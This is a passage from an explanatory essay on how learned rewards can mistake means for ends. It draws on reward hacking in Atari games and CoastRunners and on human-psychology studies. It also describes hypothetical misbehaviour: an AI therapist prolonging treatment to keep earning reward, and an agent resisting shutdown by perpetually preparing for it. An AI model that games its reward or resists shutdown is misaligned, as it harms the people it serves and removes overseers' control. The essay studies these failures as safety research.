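2. Other states have a high state value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

This expectation is an extrapolation, because Theorem 1 covers only the three-state model. Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases. A reward function learned from people is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and state value, with the same β in every state. It might overrate one means and ignore another.

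However, the failure doesn't depend on an exact mixture. In the model with M at 20 and ε at 1/100, if the other two rewards are right, any proxy reward for the means state above 20/101, or about 0.2, will trap the agent. An uneven error could miss the one state where an agent can profitably wait, or it could fall mostly on that state. We can't use the model to tell which is more likely.

Marklund and colleagues use "severe misalignment" for an average of −1, the lowest possible in this model, which may or may not be a disaster. The same researchers later proposed a stricter test for disasters. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. A robot that knocks over a vase has done worse than no robot, but hardly catastrophically, so the paper adds a second, usually much lower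 reference point, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. An agent's performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the outcome without the agent towards this second point. If the three-state world would have stayed in the common state without an agent, waiting in the means state is worse than having no agent, but the model doesn't contain enough information to show how catastrophic the loss is.

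### Games, a boat and a bicycle

Engineers encountered versions of this problem long before 2025. Marklund and colleagues quote Sutton and Barto's warning, in their 1998 textbook on reinforcement learning, that an agent rewarded for achieving subgoals may find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal.

The closest match to the three-state model comes from Atari games. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. An expert player supplied demonstrations. An annotator then compared pairs of clips, each less than two seconds long, and a neural network learned from those comparisons to predict reward. The annotator kept labelling new clips while the agent trained, so the new labels could correct errors in the predicted reward as the agent found them.

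The researchers then tried training without the corrections. They froze the finished reward network from their best run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the old ones, with game scores collapsing even as the predicted reward climbed.

Marklund and colleagues describe an agent in Montezuma's Revenge that has to climb a ladder to reach a key. It can't come back for more reward once it has completed the level, but it can stand at the top of the ladder for any length of time, and the frozen network rewarded it for being there. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, another agent moved left and right beneath a window where a suspect was hiding and collected predicted reward without catching him. Sometimes it jumped and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the network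 may also have rewarded near misses, which they count as a separate fault.

The ladder shows that an agent can get stuck at a means, but it is weaker evidence that this happened because a person had valued the means. In most of the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, the annotator was a program that chose whichever clip had the higher true score. The frozen networks probably came from those experiments, because the researchers chose the best of several runs and had only one run of each kind with human labels. A program that compares only scores doesn't take expected keys into account. Ibarz and colleagues instead attribute the problem to timing, because the network hadn't learned exactly when a reward arrives and an agent could exploit that imprecision.

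Their results with human annotators are less dramatic but closer to Alice. The annotators were contractors told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but in Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points. Hitting the ball is a means of scoring, but under the learned reward the agent got credit for the hit itself. The agent could then sometimes gain by dropping the ball on purpose and getting an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge the contractors penalised deaths, which did not lower the game's own score, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which an agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This trapped agents in repetitive behaviour that led nowhere instead of encouraging exploration.

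OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, which doesn't involve a learned reward. An agent was playing CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

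According to OpenAI, the points were simply the game's score, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Later accounts often present the targets as a reward added to help the agent learn. DeepMind (2020) calls them a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps on the way to a goal. The game roughly has both properties of the three-state model, since a boat can finish a race only once while the targets keep coming back. But the targets may be signs of progress more than means to it, because OpenAI doesn't describe them as helping a boat round the course.

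In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal, deliberately rewarding it for progress. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent was rewarded for getting closer to the goal instead of for reaching it, and it learned to circle the goal at varying distances without ever arriving. An agent can accumulate reward by circling whenever it gains more by riding closer than it loses by riding away.

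All of these cases came before Theorem 1, so none was designed to test it. Marklund and colleagues ended their 2025 paper by calling for studies of how the failure appears in real environments. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct test, and their own two later papers on misspecified goals are mainly theoretical.

### A therapist, a shutdown and a petition

Outside games, the examples are hypothetical. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who may wash their hands or check their locks repeatedly. Human therapists often expose a patient to the thought that triggers the habit and ask him to hold off, at first for perhaps a minute and later for longer. If developers learn a proxy from people's choices between transcripts of professional sessions, it will probably give some reward for each short success, since good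 sessions early in treatment contain them. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist, so a cure ends the reward, and the AI might keep the patient at one-minute exercises for years.

In Marklund and colleagues' other example, someone wants an agent to switch itself off, and the proxy gives it a little reward for each step in that direction. If the agent can repeat those steps, it gets more reward by staying on and always preparing to shut down. The usual worry is that an AI system will resist shutdown because staying on is a means to almost any goal, but this agent resists without having any further goal to protect.

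Dana could run into the same problem. Suppose she dislikes collecting signatures but spends her evenings on it to save her shop, and an assistant learns from this to treat signatures as good in themselves. There are always more signatures to collect, so the assistant might keep the petition open past the council's deadline. Dana would then lose the vote, even though the assistant had correctly noticed that she wanted every signature.

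She would presumably notice and correct it. Marklund and colleagues expect that a company selling the AI therapist would do the same, but they warn that the repaired AI might then treat another means as an end and need another repair. They would prefer a method that doesn't depend on catching each bad behaviour after it appears.

In another paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known cases of agents exploiting a faulty reward are benign, and that designers can usually fix a particular fault once they have found it. They worry about very capable agents that pursue a fixed goal defined only by outcomes, because such agents can choose among so many strategies that nobody could list the bad ones in advance. They prove that, under certain conditions, a safe proxy would have to contain an impractical amount of information about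 what people want. Acting at random is safe under the same conditions, much as the coin-tossing agent did better than the one that maximised its proxy.

One of those conditions is severe. In the main theorem, the agent can't use what it learns about the value of one outcome to judge any other. A second theorem lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. People generalise much more widely, and a learned reward function may too, in which case it could need far less information than the theorems require.

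The proof also assumes that the goal never changes. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest either limiting an agent's capabilities or letting it keep learning people's preferences while it works. The Atari experiments give the second suggestion some support. While new labels were still coming in, Ibarz and colleagues saw the true score drop temporarily as the predicted reward rose. They found lasting exploitation only after they froze the feedback.

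## Do people want to win disputes and beat rival groups for their own sake?

Dana collects signatures only to save her shop, and she may want the rival group to lose for the same reason. People usually get something from winning an argument or a vote, but that doesn't show that they want to win only as a means. Some people, in some disputes, may want to win at least partly for its own sake.

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky gives a reason for distinguishing means from ends. One person says that banning guns will lower crime, and another says that it will raise crime. Both want less crime and disagree only about what a ban would cause, which better evidence could in principle settle. In an angry argument, though, each decides that the other must be a sociopath who wants to kill. Yudkowsky thinks this is psychologically implausible. He suspects that people make this mistake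 because "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same kind of belief, although banning guns is a means to saving lives.

He doesn't think every dispute is like this. He sees an argument about female circumcision, for example, as more than a disagreement about how best to achieve something both sides want. Even the gun dispute may be mixed, because someone who opposes a ban may also value freedom, for itself or for what it brings. If a trustworthy study showed that a ban would halve crime, an opponent who cared only about crime would change sides, but one who also cared about freedom might not.

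So opponents can share an aim without noticing it, but once they start arguing, they may also want to win. Two people who both want less crime could each go on wanting to win even if the crime figures were settled. Yudkowsky offers no data on how common this is, but psychologists and political scientists have run relevant experiments.

### Arguing to win and arguing to learn

In *The Influence of Social Interaction on Intuitions of Objectivity and Subjectivity*, Fisher, Knobe and colleagues (2017) compared arguing to win with arguing to learn. They recruited 130 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paired those who disagreed about subjects such as abortion and same-sex marriage. Each pair had three four-minute exchanges in a private chat room. The researchers told some pairs that the exchange was highly competitive and that their task was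 to outperform the other person, and told the rest that it was highly cooperative and that their task was to learn as much as they could.

After each exchange, the participants privately rated how much they agreed that, since people hold opposite views on the issue, at least one side must be wrong. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the competitors averaged 4.24 and the learners 3.39, a difference of half a standard deviation.

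Three further experiments dropped the conversation. Participants wrote essays for a reader they expected to compete with or learn from, but no exchange followed.

| Set-up | Participants | Competitors' average | Learners' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live chat | 130 | 4.24 | 3.39 |
| Essays, same statement | 213 | 4.76 | 4.33 |
| Essays, new question: is there an objectively true answer? | 250 | 5.33 | 4.85 |
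| Essays, same statement, with ratings stored anonymously | 250 | 4.65 | 4.08 |

The competitors in the first essay experiment were more inclined than the learners to think that somebody had to be wrong. But they were no more confident of their own positions (6.02 against 6.09 out of 7), and independent readers found their essays no more one-sided.

Fisher and colleagues also checked whether the learners were just better at seeing the other side. In another group of 199 people, they asked some to answer questions as their opponent would, and this made no difference to the ratings (4.48 against 4.47). Participants also don't seem to have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last experiment, the researchers asked everyone what the study was about, and nobody connected the instructions with the ratings. However, the instructions differed in more than the goal.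 Competitors had to "justify" their positions and learners had to "share" them, and having to justify a position might make anyone think that there is a right answer.

This looks like a passing state, since a few sentences of instruction were enough to bring it on. But the researchers had told people to try to win, and in the chat experiment they paid a small bonus for each completed argument, whether people won or lost. Most people who tried to win were presumably doing so as a means of doing the task properly. The experiments therefore can't show whether someone who picks a fight unprompted wants to win it for its own sake.

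These results do suggest that the competitive state is common. Another 100 people rated the same statement without talking to anyone or expecting to, and their average was 4.44, close to that of the competitors in the chat room. Fisher and colleagues conclude that trying to learn lowers people's ratings, while being told to compete leaves them roughly unchanged. The comparison is between separate samples, and it may not hold for milder topics, because the researchers chose ones that people expected to argue about heatedly.

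Fisher and colleagues also cite earlier work by Goodwin and Darley, who found that people who treat a moral question as objective are less comfortable with disagreement, readier to judge their opponents immoral and less willing to change their minds. This is a correlation, but it suggests how two people who both want less crime might come to think of each other as sociopaths. If somebody asks Dana what she wants on the night before the council votes, she may answer as a competitor, and a month later she may answer differently. She may have calmed down by then, or she may only have forgotten why she cared, so the later answer isn't necessarily truer.

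### Cheering with facts

People who want their side to win may also misstate the facts. Supporters of the two main American parties often give different answers to factual questions about politics. They may believe those answers, or they may give them only to support their party. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, ran two experiments to find out, offering small payments for correct answers and for admitting "don't know". The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans. They conclude that the apparent gap in beliefs may be more illusory than real. They also found that Americans know little about politics but often recognise that they don't know.

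A hypothetical example shows why they paid for both correct answers and "don't know" answers. A voter thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that unemployment fell under a president she dislikes, but she would enjoy saying that it rose. If a correct answer pays a dollar, "fell" is worth 80 cents to her on average and "rose" is worth 20, so saying "rose" costs her 60 cents. If she has no idea what happened, each answer is worth 50 cents, so saying "rose" costs her nothing. But if "don't know" pays 70 cents, saying "rose" costs her 20 cents on average.

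One survey answer can't win an election, so people who cheer for their party in a survey are probably not doing it to help the party win. They may just like siding with their party, which would make cheering a minor goal in itself. They will give it up for a little money, but a weak wish can still be for something people value for its own sake. Cheering could also be a habit of speech or a way to look loyal to the interviewer.

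The effect of the money also has a rival explanation, which is that a payment might make respondents think about the question for the first time, rather than make them honest about what they believed all along. According to *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of this research, it is unsettled how much survey answers reflect beliefs people already held and how much people construct them on the spot.

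Either way, the result complicates the usual account of sub-goals, because an end can look like a means as well as the reverse. In Yudkowsky's decision system, Dana wants the plan to fail because she believes it threatens her shop. If she is cheering, she says it threatens her shop because she wants it to fail. Anyone who asked for her reasons would then hear a good instrumental one, although she had produced it to support a wish she already had.

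### Groups with nothing to fight about

Dana and her rivals have a street to argue over. Tajfel, Billig, Bundy and Flament (1971) tried to find out how much rivalry remains when people have no such reason for it. According to *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, boys aged 14 and 15 guessed the number of dots on a screen or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The researchers then privately told each boy his group, which was supposedly based on his answers but was really random. No boy knew who else was in his group.

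Each boy then divided money between pairs of other boys, whom he knew only by a code number and a group. He never gave any to himself. In the experiment with the paintings, which according to Neeson, in *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination*, involved 48 boys from one school in Bristol, a boy chose one of thirteen pairs of numbers at a time. Here are four of the pairs from one version:

| Member of own group gets | Member of other group gets | Own group's lead | Total |
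|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 25 | −6 | 44 |
| 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| 12 | 11 | 1 | 23 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

A boy who wanted as much as possible for his own group would choose 19 and 25, and so would a boy who wanted to get as much money as possible from the researchers. But InThinking, a teaching site, explains that the boys were willing to give their own group fewer points to widen its lead, so they left with less than they could have had.

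In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) reviewed this and later experiments and reported that staying ahead mattered more to participants than their own group's gain, but that fairness mattered too. A boy who cared about fairness would also have reason to avoid 19 and 25, so one who chose 13 and 13 needn't have felt any rivalry. Choosing 12 and 11 is stronger evidence of rivalry, because it gives a boy's own group one point less than the equal split and the other group two points less, and the only gain is a one-point lead.

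Researchers have proposed several explanations that don't involve wanting the other group beaten. One is that the boys might have favoured people who seemed to share their taste in paintings. Billig and Tajfel tested this in 1973 by telling participants that the groups were random, and the favouritism remained. A concern for reputation is also an unlikely explanation, since the boys chose anonymously.

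It is harder to rule out that participants were guessing what the researchers wanted. If an adult sorts boys into groups and asks them to hand out money by group, the boys may well think the groups are supposed to compete. Tajfel and Turner reply that participants questioned afterwards had no shared idea of how they ought to behave, and that the tiny minority who had any idea of the hypothesis didn't always act on it. They also ask why so slight a hint should lead to competition when the groups could have cooperated to get as much money as possible from the researchers. One answer is that participants might have learned at school to expect groups to compete. Hartstone and Augoustinos (1995), in *The minimal group paradigm*, noted that most of these experiments had used just two groups, and being one of two teams may itself suggest a contest.

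Participants may also have expected something back. Each boy knew that others were dividing money too, and could hope that members of his group would favour him if that was the custom. Karp, Jin and colleagues tested this in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (1993). The favouritism disappeared when participants would receive a fixed sum whatever the others chose. This suggests that favouring one's own group is often a means of getting favours back. Expected favours explain the choice of 12 and 11 less easily, because a boy who hopes his group will be generous to him has no obvious reason to take a point from it.

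In Tajfel and Turner's own theory, staying ahead is also a means, but to self-esteem rather than money. People's view of themselves comes partly from the groups they belong to, and they judge those groups by comparing them with others. To feel good about being in the Klee group, a boy needs it to be better than the Kandinsky group at something, and money was the only thing the researchers had given him to compare.

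On this theory, people should compete hardest with groups that they compare themselves with. In an experiment by Turner and Brown, children divided payments between their own group and others. Although the sums were large enough to matter to them, staying ahead influenced their choices most. They were less fair to a group whose performance they had reason to compare with their own than to one that was irrelevant. This is evidence against the idea that they simply enjoyed seeing other groups lose, but they could still have wanted to beat one particular rival for its own sake. An experiment that lets people favour their group also reminds them that they have one, so it is difficult to show that getting ahead itself raises self-esteem.

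Tajfel and Turner distinguish *realistic* competition, over something both groups want, from *social* competition, over which group is better. They expect the losers of a realistic competition to resent the winners, but the losers of a social competition may accept the result if they think the rules were fair. Dana could be in both kinds of competition at once. If she stopped caring about the group after losing a fair vote, even though the plan went ahead, she probably wanted to show that her side was better. If she stayed angry for as long as her shop was in danger, she probably wanted to protect the shop.

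The favouritism itself has replicated well. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe a 2025 study that found it in all 20 countries examined, although its strength varied. They also summarise a review by Pechar and Kranton (2017) of more than four decades of experiments. People favoured their own group more after researchers had primed them with loyalty or competitiveness, or made them feel that they had chosen their group, and less after researchers had stressed equality. This sensitivity to circumstances makes the favouritism look more like a passing state than a fixed end, though circumstances can also make a fixed end easier or harder to act on, as when a music lover may not think about music at a funeral.

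### Would people pay to hurt the other side?

The boys' choices mixed helping one group with holding back the other. Other experiments separate the two by letting people harm others without gaining anything themselves. In Zizzo and Oswald's (2001) *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, participants could pay to destroy other people's money, and most did. This could reflect a wish to see others lose for its own sake, but many of the destroyers seemed to care whether the others deserved their money, so they may have been trying to correct an unfair result. The participants also acted as individuals, with no group to defend.

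Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *In-Group Love and Out-Group Hate as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, put people into two groups and gave each person some money. Participants could keep the money or contribute it to one of two pools. Both pools helped their own group equally, but the second also took money from the other group, so contributors could harm their rivals at no extra cost. Almost all the contributions went to the first pool.

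That counts against a general appetite for beating other groups, at least among people with no quarrel. Weisel and Böhm (2015) used a similar game with football fans and supporters of political parties, who already had rivals. They too were mostly reluctant to do active harm, except to a rival group defined by its moral views. Someone who harms a group she considers immoral may want it to suffer, or she may be punishing it as a means of weakening it or deterring others. We can't tell these motives apart from the game's results.

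Dana might well be such an exception. If she thinks of the group as neighbours with a bad idea for the street, the experiments suggest she would rather save her shop without hurting them. If she sees them as people who don't care whom they ruin, she may be willing to hurt them even when her shop gains nothing.

### When a means outlives its purpose

A wish to win can begin as a means to something else and become an end in itself. The American psychologist Gordon Allport described this kind of change in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). He was arguing against psychologists who explained every adult motive by a few inborn drives. Allport accepted that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but thought they could become independent of them, which he called *functional autonomy*.

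One of Allport's examples is a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker, but he still longs for the sea. Another is a good workman who can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money and nobody will praise him for it. Allport also cited an experiment in which a researcher irritated rats' ears with a chemical, which made them scratch. Weeks later the ears had healed, but the rats were still scratching far more than other rats.

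The workman would defend his standards if anyone challenged them, and would probably be ashamed to drop them, but nobody would say that the rats had come to value scratching. Allport later distinguished these two kinds of autonomy in *Pattern and Growth in Personality* (1961). He called the workman's kind *propriate*, because it involves interests and values that are part of a person's sense of who she is. The rats' kind, *perseverative* autonomy, covers habits and routines that simply keep going.

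If Dana's wish becomes autonomous, as the workman's did, defeating the plan has a utility of its own for her. An ideal decision system never changes its utilities like this, but people may do it often. The change resembles the error of rewarding an AI for a means, except that the AI's reward is supposed to match what somebody else wants, so it can be wrong. Dana's new end isn't a mistake merely because it used to be a means. Many friendships, for example, begin because two people are useful to each other, and the friends later come to value the friendship itself.

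Allport's idea is easy to overuse, because a motive that outlasts its first purpose may now serve another that nobody has noticed. The banker may miss the company of a crew more than the sea, in which case a good club might satisfy him. Dana may have made friends in the campaign and want to keep meeting them on Thursday evenings. Her wish for the group's defeat would then be a means to that new end.

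### What Dana's persistence tells us

Dana still wants the group to lose after learning that her shop is equally safe either way. If she believes the figures, this is good evidence that protecting the shop isn't her only reason. It is much weaker evidence about which other explanation is true, because they all predict that the wish will last for a while.

Suppose that habit, loyalty to the café next door and a wish for the defeat as such are equally likely at first, at one in three each. Suppose too that Dana would still want the group to lose with probability 0.8 if it were habit, 0.9 if it were loyalty and 1 if it were an end. These numbers are invented, but any numbers this close together have much the same effect. Once we learn that she does still want it, the probability that the defeat is an end becomes

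1 / (0.8 + 0.9 + 1) ≈ 0.37

The probability has risen by less than four percentage points. The experiments add other explanations that would also predict persistence, such as pride in her side and the competitive state of mind that a campaign sustains, and each of them lowers the probability somewhat.

Evidence would be far more useful if the explanations gave it different probabilities. Suppose the group drops the plan, the café does well, and two years later Dana is still delighted to hear that the group has lost a vote in another town. If her delight had a probability of 0.2 under habit, 0.1 under loyalty and 0.9 under a wish for defeat as such, the probability of the last explanation would rise to about 0.78. Pride in her side could explain her delight almost as well if she still spends her Thursdays with the old campaigners, but if she has lost touch with them all and has nobody to share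 the news with, it is harder to see what she gets from it besides the defeat itself.

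## Can a person's choices alone show what they ultimately want?

Suppose that two explanations of Dana's campaign seem equally likely: she wants her shop to be safe, or she wants the rivals beaten. She then votes against the street plan. If she would do that with probability 0.9 on either account, her vote leaves the odds where they were:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5

What a person chooses depends both on what she wants and on what she thinks her options will lead to, so someone who sees only the choice can usually explain it in several ways. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a woman who wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly and is asked which of two short clips she prefers. In clip A the robot takes one step left, to the edge of a grid, and in clip B it takes two steps right. If she thinks the left edge is a dead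 end, she will prefer B. If she thinks the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, she will prefer A, though her goal is the same. Someone who just liked to see the robot on the left would also pick A. Seeing the same choice a hundred times would not show which explanation is right.

### Two models of a choice

To learn rewards from comparisons like this one, an AI needs a model of how people choose. In the standard model, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues popularised in 2017, a clip's score is the sum of the rewards collected during it:

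score = Σ r(s)

Marklund and Van Roy add the state value of the last state, which here means the reward the person expects to follow, whether or not she is right:

score = Σ r(s) + V(last state)

In both models, if one clip's score is x higher than another's, the probability of choosing it is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88.

To see the difference, suppose the grid is a row of six cells with the treasure in the sixth. The robot starts in the second cell, and each step costs 1. Clip A then scores −1 in the standard model and clip B scores −2, so the woman should prefer A with probability 0.73, whatever she believes about the edge. In the other model, her beliefs matter. If the edge is a dead end, the robot needs five more steps after clip A but only two after clip B. The scores are −6 and −4, and she prefers B with probability 0.88. If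 the grid wraps round, the robot needs only one more step after clip A, so the scores are −2 and −4 and she prefers A with the same probability. (The treasure's own reward is the same each time and cancels out.)

The second model seems closer to how people choose. A chess player who wants only to win will prefer a clip where her side captures the queen, because she expects to win from there. Marklund and Van Roy also point to experiments by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in which the rewards learned under the standard model partly reflected rewards people still expected.

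### What the standard model learns from such choices

If people choose in the second way but an AI assumes the first, it can mistake the value of a state for a reward. Theorem 2 of the 2025 paper by Marklund and colleagues shows that the learned reward equals the state value plus a constant if the AI has unlimited data, each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, directly or through a chain of others.

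Both clips begin in the same state, so that state's reward cancels out, and the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two states where the clips end. The AI's model has no term for the future, so it can match her choices only by giving those two states rewards that differ by the same amount. Since the comparisons link every state to every other, this fixes all the learned rewards except for one constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect behaviour.

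Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state model. Suppose the reward at the end, M, is 20 and the chance of leaving the common state, ε, is 1/100. The learned rewards are then the state values from before, which are 0 for the common state, 18.6 for the means and 19.8 for the end. Waiting at the means earns a learned reward of 18.6 a step, while the round trip that people want averages (18.6 + 19.8) / 102, or about 0.38. So the agent waits at the means, where its true reward is −1 a step, the worst possible.

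This no longer requires a very valuable end. The theorem holds for every ε between 0 and 1, provided that

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

With ε at 1/100, M only has to be above about 1.01. But the proof covers only single-step clips. Marklund and colleagues say longer clips would produce a mixture of reward and state value, and they expect severe misalignment there too.

### Learning the goal and the belief together

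To address this, Marklund and Van Roy propose that the AI estimate both the reward r and the state value V from the same choices. This can work because a clip's score includes the reward of every state it passes through, but the state value of only the last one. A state that people like only as a stepping stone therefore raises a clip's score when the clip ends there, but not when the clip continues past it.

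Their Alignment Theorem makes this precise. It assumes that some reward function captures the person's preferences between whole futures, and that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. Under these assumptions, if a reward function and a value function together fit all her choices between clips, the reward function also ranks whole futures as she would. This holds even if her beliefs about what follows a clip are wrong. But the theorem applies only if she imagines a future in which the effects of any one clip eventually fade. If Dana thinks losing the vote would close her shop for good, the theorem as stated doesn't cover her case.

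Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and re-enter on the opposite side, so she placed a high value on all the corners. The method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed roughly 15,000 choices, or 600 per grid cell, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated people chose exactly according to the model, and real people may not.

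The method learned faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the state values then cancelled out. Something similar might work for Dana if she compares two stories that both end with her shop safe and the plan abandoned. In one, the group lost a public vote, and in the other, it withdrew the plan by letter. If she prefers the first story, she seems to care about the defeat itself. But the endings have to match in everything that matters to her later. A group that has lost in public may find it harder to propose another plan, so Dana could prefer the public vote only to protect her shop.

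### Rewarding progress safely

Engineers often want to reward an agent for progress, because it might otherwise take a very long time to stumble on the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that does no harm. The designer picks a *potential* Φ, a number for each state that says roughly how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

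F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent gains by moving to a more promising state but pays the gain back if it retreats. Over the first two steps, with the second discounted by γ, the extra rewards come to

γ Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ [γ Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ² Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The middle term has cancelled, and the same happens at every later step. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the last term shrinks to zero as the steps continue, leaving −Φ(s₀). This amount depends only on where the agent started, so it is the same for every strategy and can't change which one is best.

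An ordinary reward for progress lacks this property, so the agent riding the bicycle could earn reward by circling its goal. If it earns a point for each metre it gets closer and loses nothing for riding away, a circle that goes from 10 metres away to 8 and back earns 2 points. If the reward is instead based on a potential equal to minus the distance, and γ is 1, the agent gains 2 points and then loses 2, so circling earns nothing. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known faults in shaping to rewards that lack the potential form, and showed how to build potentials from distances and subgoals.

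In the three-state model, if the potential is each state's value and γ is 1, the agent gains 18.6 for reaching the means and another 1.2 for reaching the end, then loses 19.8 when it returns to the common state. It gains nothing by waiting at the means. So an AI can safely use people's knowledge that the means is valuable, as long as it rewards the agent for reaching the means, not for staying there.

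*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other kind of extra reward may make a worse strategy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. An online chapter, *Reward Shaping*, notes that the proof assumes something about which transitions between states are possible, so some other bonuses may be harmless in a particular setting. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another explanation of why potentials are safe. For several learning methods, adding the shaping reward has the same effect as giving the agent suitable initial estimates of how good its actions are. The agent can correct those estimates as it learns, but it has no reason to correct a reward.

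But if shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best, someone who only watches the best behaviour can't detect it. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies how to infer rewards from behaviour, watching an agent in one fixed environment identifies its reward function except for shaping of this kind and differences in cases that never arise. One version of Dana might feel pleased at every step towards saving her shop and equally displeased at every setback, while another might feel nothing until the council votes. If the first Dana's feelings balance in the way the formula requires, both will campaign in the same way.

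### Mistaking advantage for reward

Perhaps people judge a clip by how good the decisions in it were. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, studied this possibility using the *advantage* of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. The advantage is therefore 0 for the best action and negative for any other. Knox and colleagues compare two clips in which an agent takes two steps and loses 1 point on each. In one clip both steps are the best available, while in the other the agent ends up 4 points worse off than it could have been. The standard model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, but most people would presumably prefer the first. The researchers had earlier found that real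 people's choices fitted the advantage model better than the standard one.

An AI that assumes the standard model will then learn advantages and treat them as rewards. Unlike treating state values as rewards, this leaves the best strategies unchanged if the AI learns the advantages exactly. The best action in every state has a reward of 0 and no action has a positive reward, so an agent can't do better than always taking the best action. In the three-state example, waiting at the means has an advantage of about −1.19, because the agent gets a reward of −1 for the step and misses the 0.19 it could have averaged.

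The contrast with Theorem 3 depends partly on what the AI can attach a reward to. If each action has only one possible result and both clips start in the same state, judging clips by their total advantage leads to the same choices as judging them by the reward so far plus the final state's value, because the starting state's value cancels out. But Marklund and colleagues attach rewards to states, so a state that is only a means gets the same reward however long the agent has been there. Knox and colleagues attach rewards to actions, so moving on can earn more than waiting.

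Errors in the learned advantages can still do harm. If the two clips in each comparison are equally long, adding the same number to every reward doesn't affect how well the AI predicts people's choices, so the data don't show whether the best action should get 0, 0.1 or −0.1. If the agent can go round in a loop, a reward of 0.1 per step will make it do so forever and never finish the task. At −0.1 per step, it will try to finish as soon as it can, even if it would do better to carry on.

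Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They compared agents that treated the learned advantages as rewards with agents that took whichever action had the highest learned advantage. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the loops correctly predicted which agent would do better. In the other two, both agents did nearly as well as possible. Including clips that continued after the task had ended, with a reward of 0 for each further step, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

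They suggest that developers who fine-tuned chatbots on human preferences may have been learning advantages without realising it. The usual method treats each reply as a separate task. This is reasonable if the learned numbers are advantages, but makes little sense if they are rewards in a long conversation. That might help explain why the method works so well despite its poor model of how people choose.

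Advantages also depend on what a person believes. Suppose the woman with the robot wrongly thinks that the grid wraps round, and an AI knows that it doesn't. If the AI assumes that she knows this too, it will explain her choice of clip A by inferring a large reward at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy worked out when each kind of AI would be sure to learn a reward function that ranks strategies as the person would, given unlimited choices:

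| How the person really chooses | AI assumes reward so far | AI assumes advantage | AI assumes reward so far plus state value |
|---|---|---|---|
| By reward so far | Yes | No | Yes |
| By advantage, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By advantage, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| By reward so far plus state value | No | No | Yes |

The last column is the strongest, but even there the AI fails if people judge decisions by advantage and have false beliefs about their consequences, as many voters may well do.

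### What new circumstances add

Suppose that after Dana's vote the rivals propose something that would help her shop. If she only wants the shop to be safe, she would support the proposal with probability 0.9. If she wants the rivals beaten, she would support it with probability 0.2. She supports it, and the probability that she was protecting her shop becomes

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

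If she had opposed it, the probability would have fallen to about 0.11. One choice in new circumstances is better evidence than any number of repeated votes, because the shop's safety and the rivals' defeat no longer go together.

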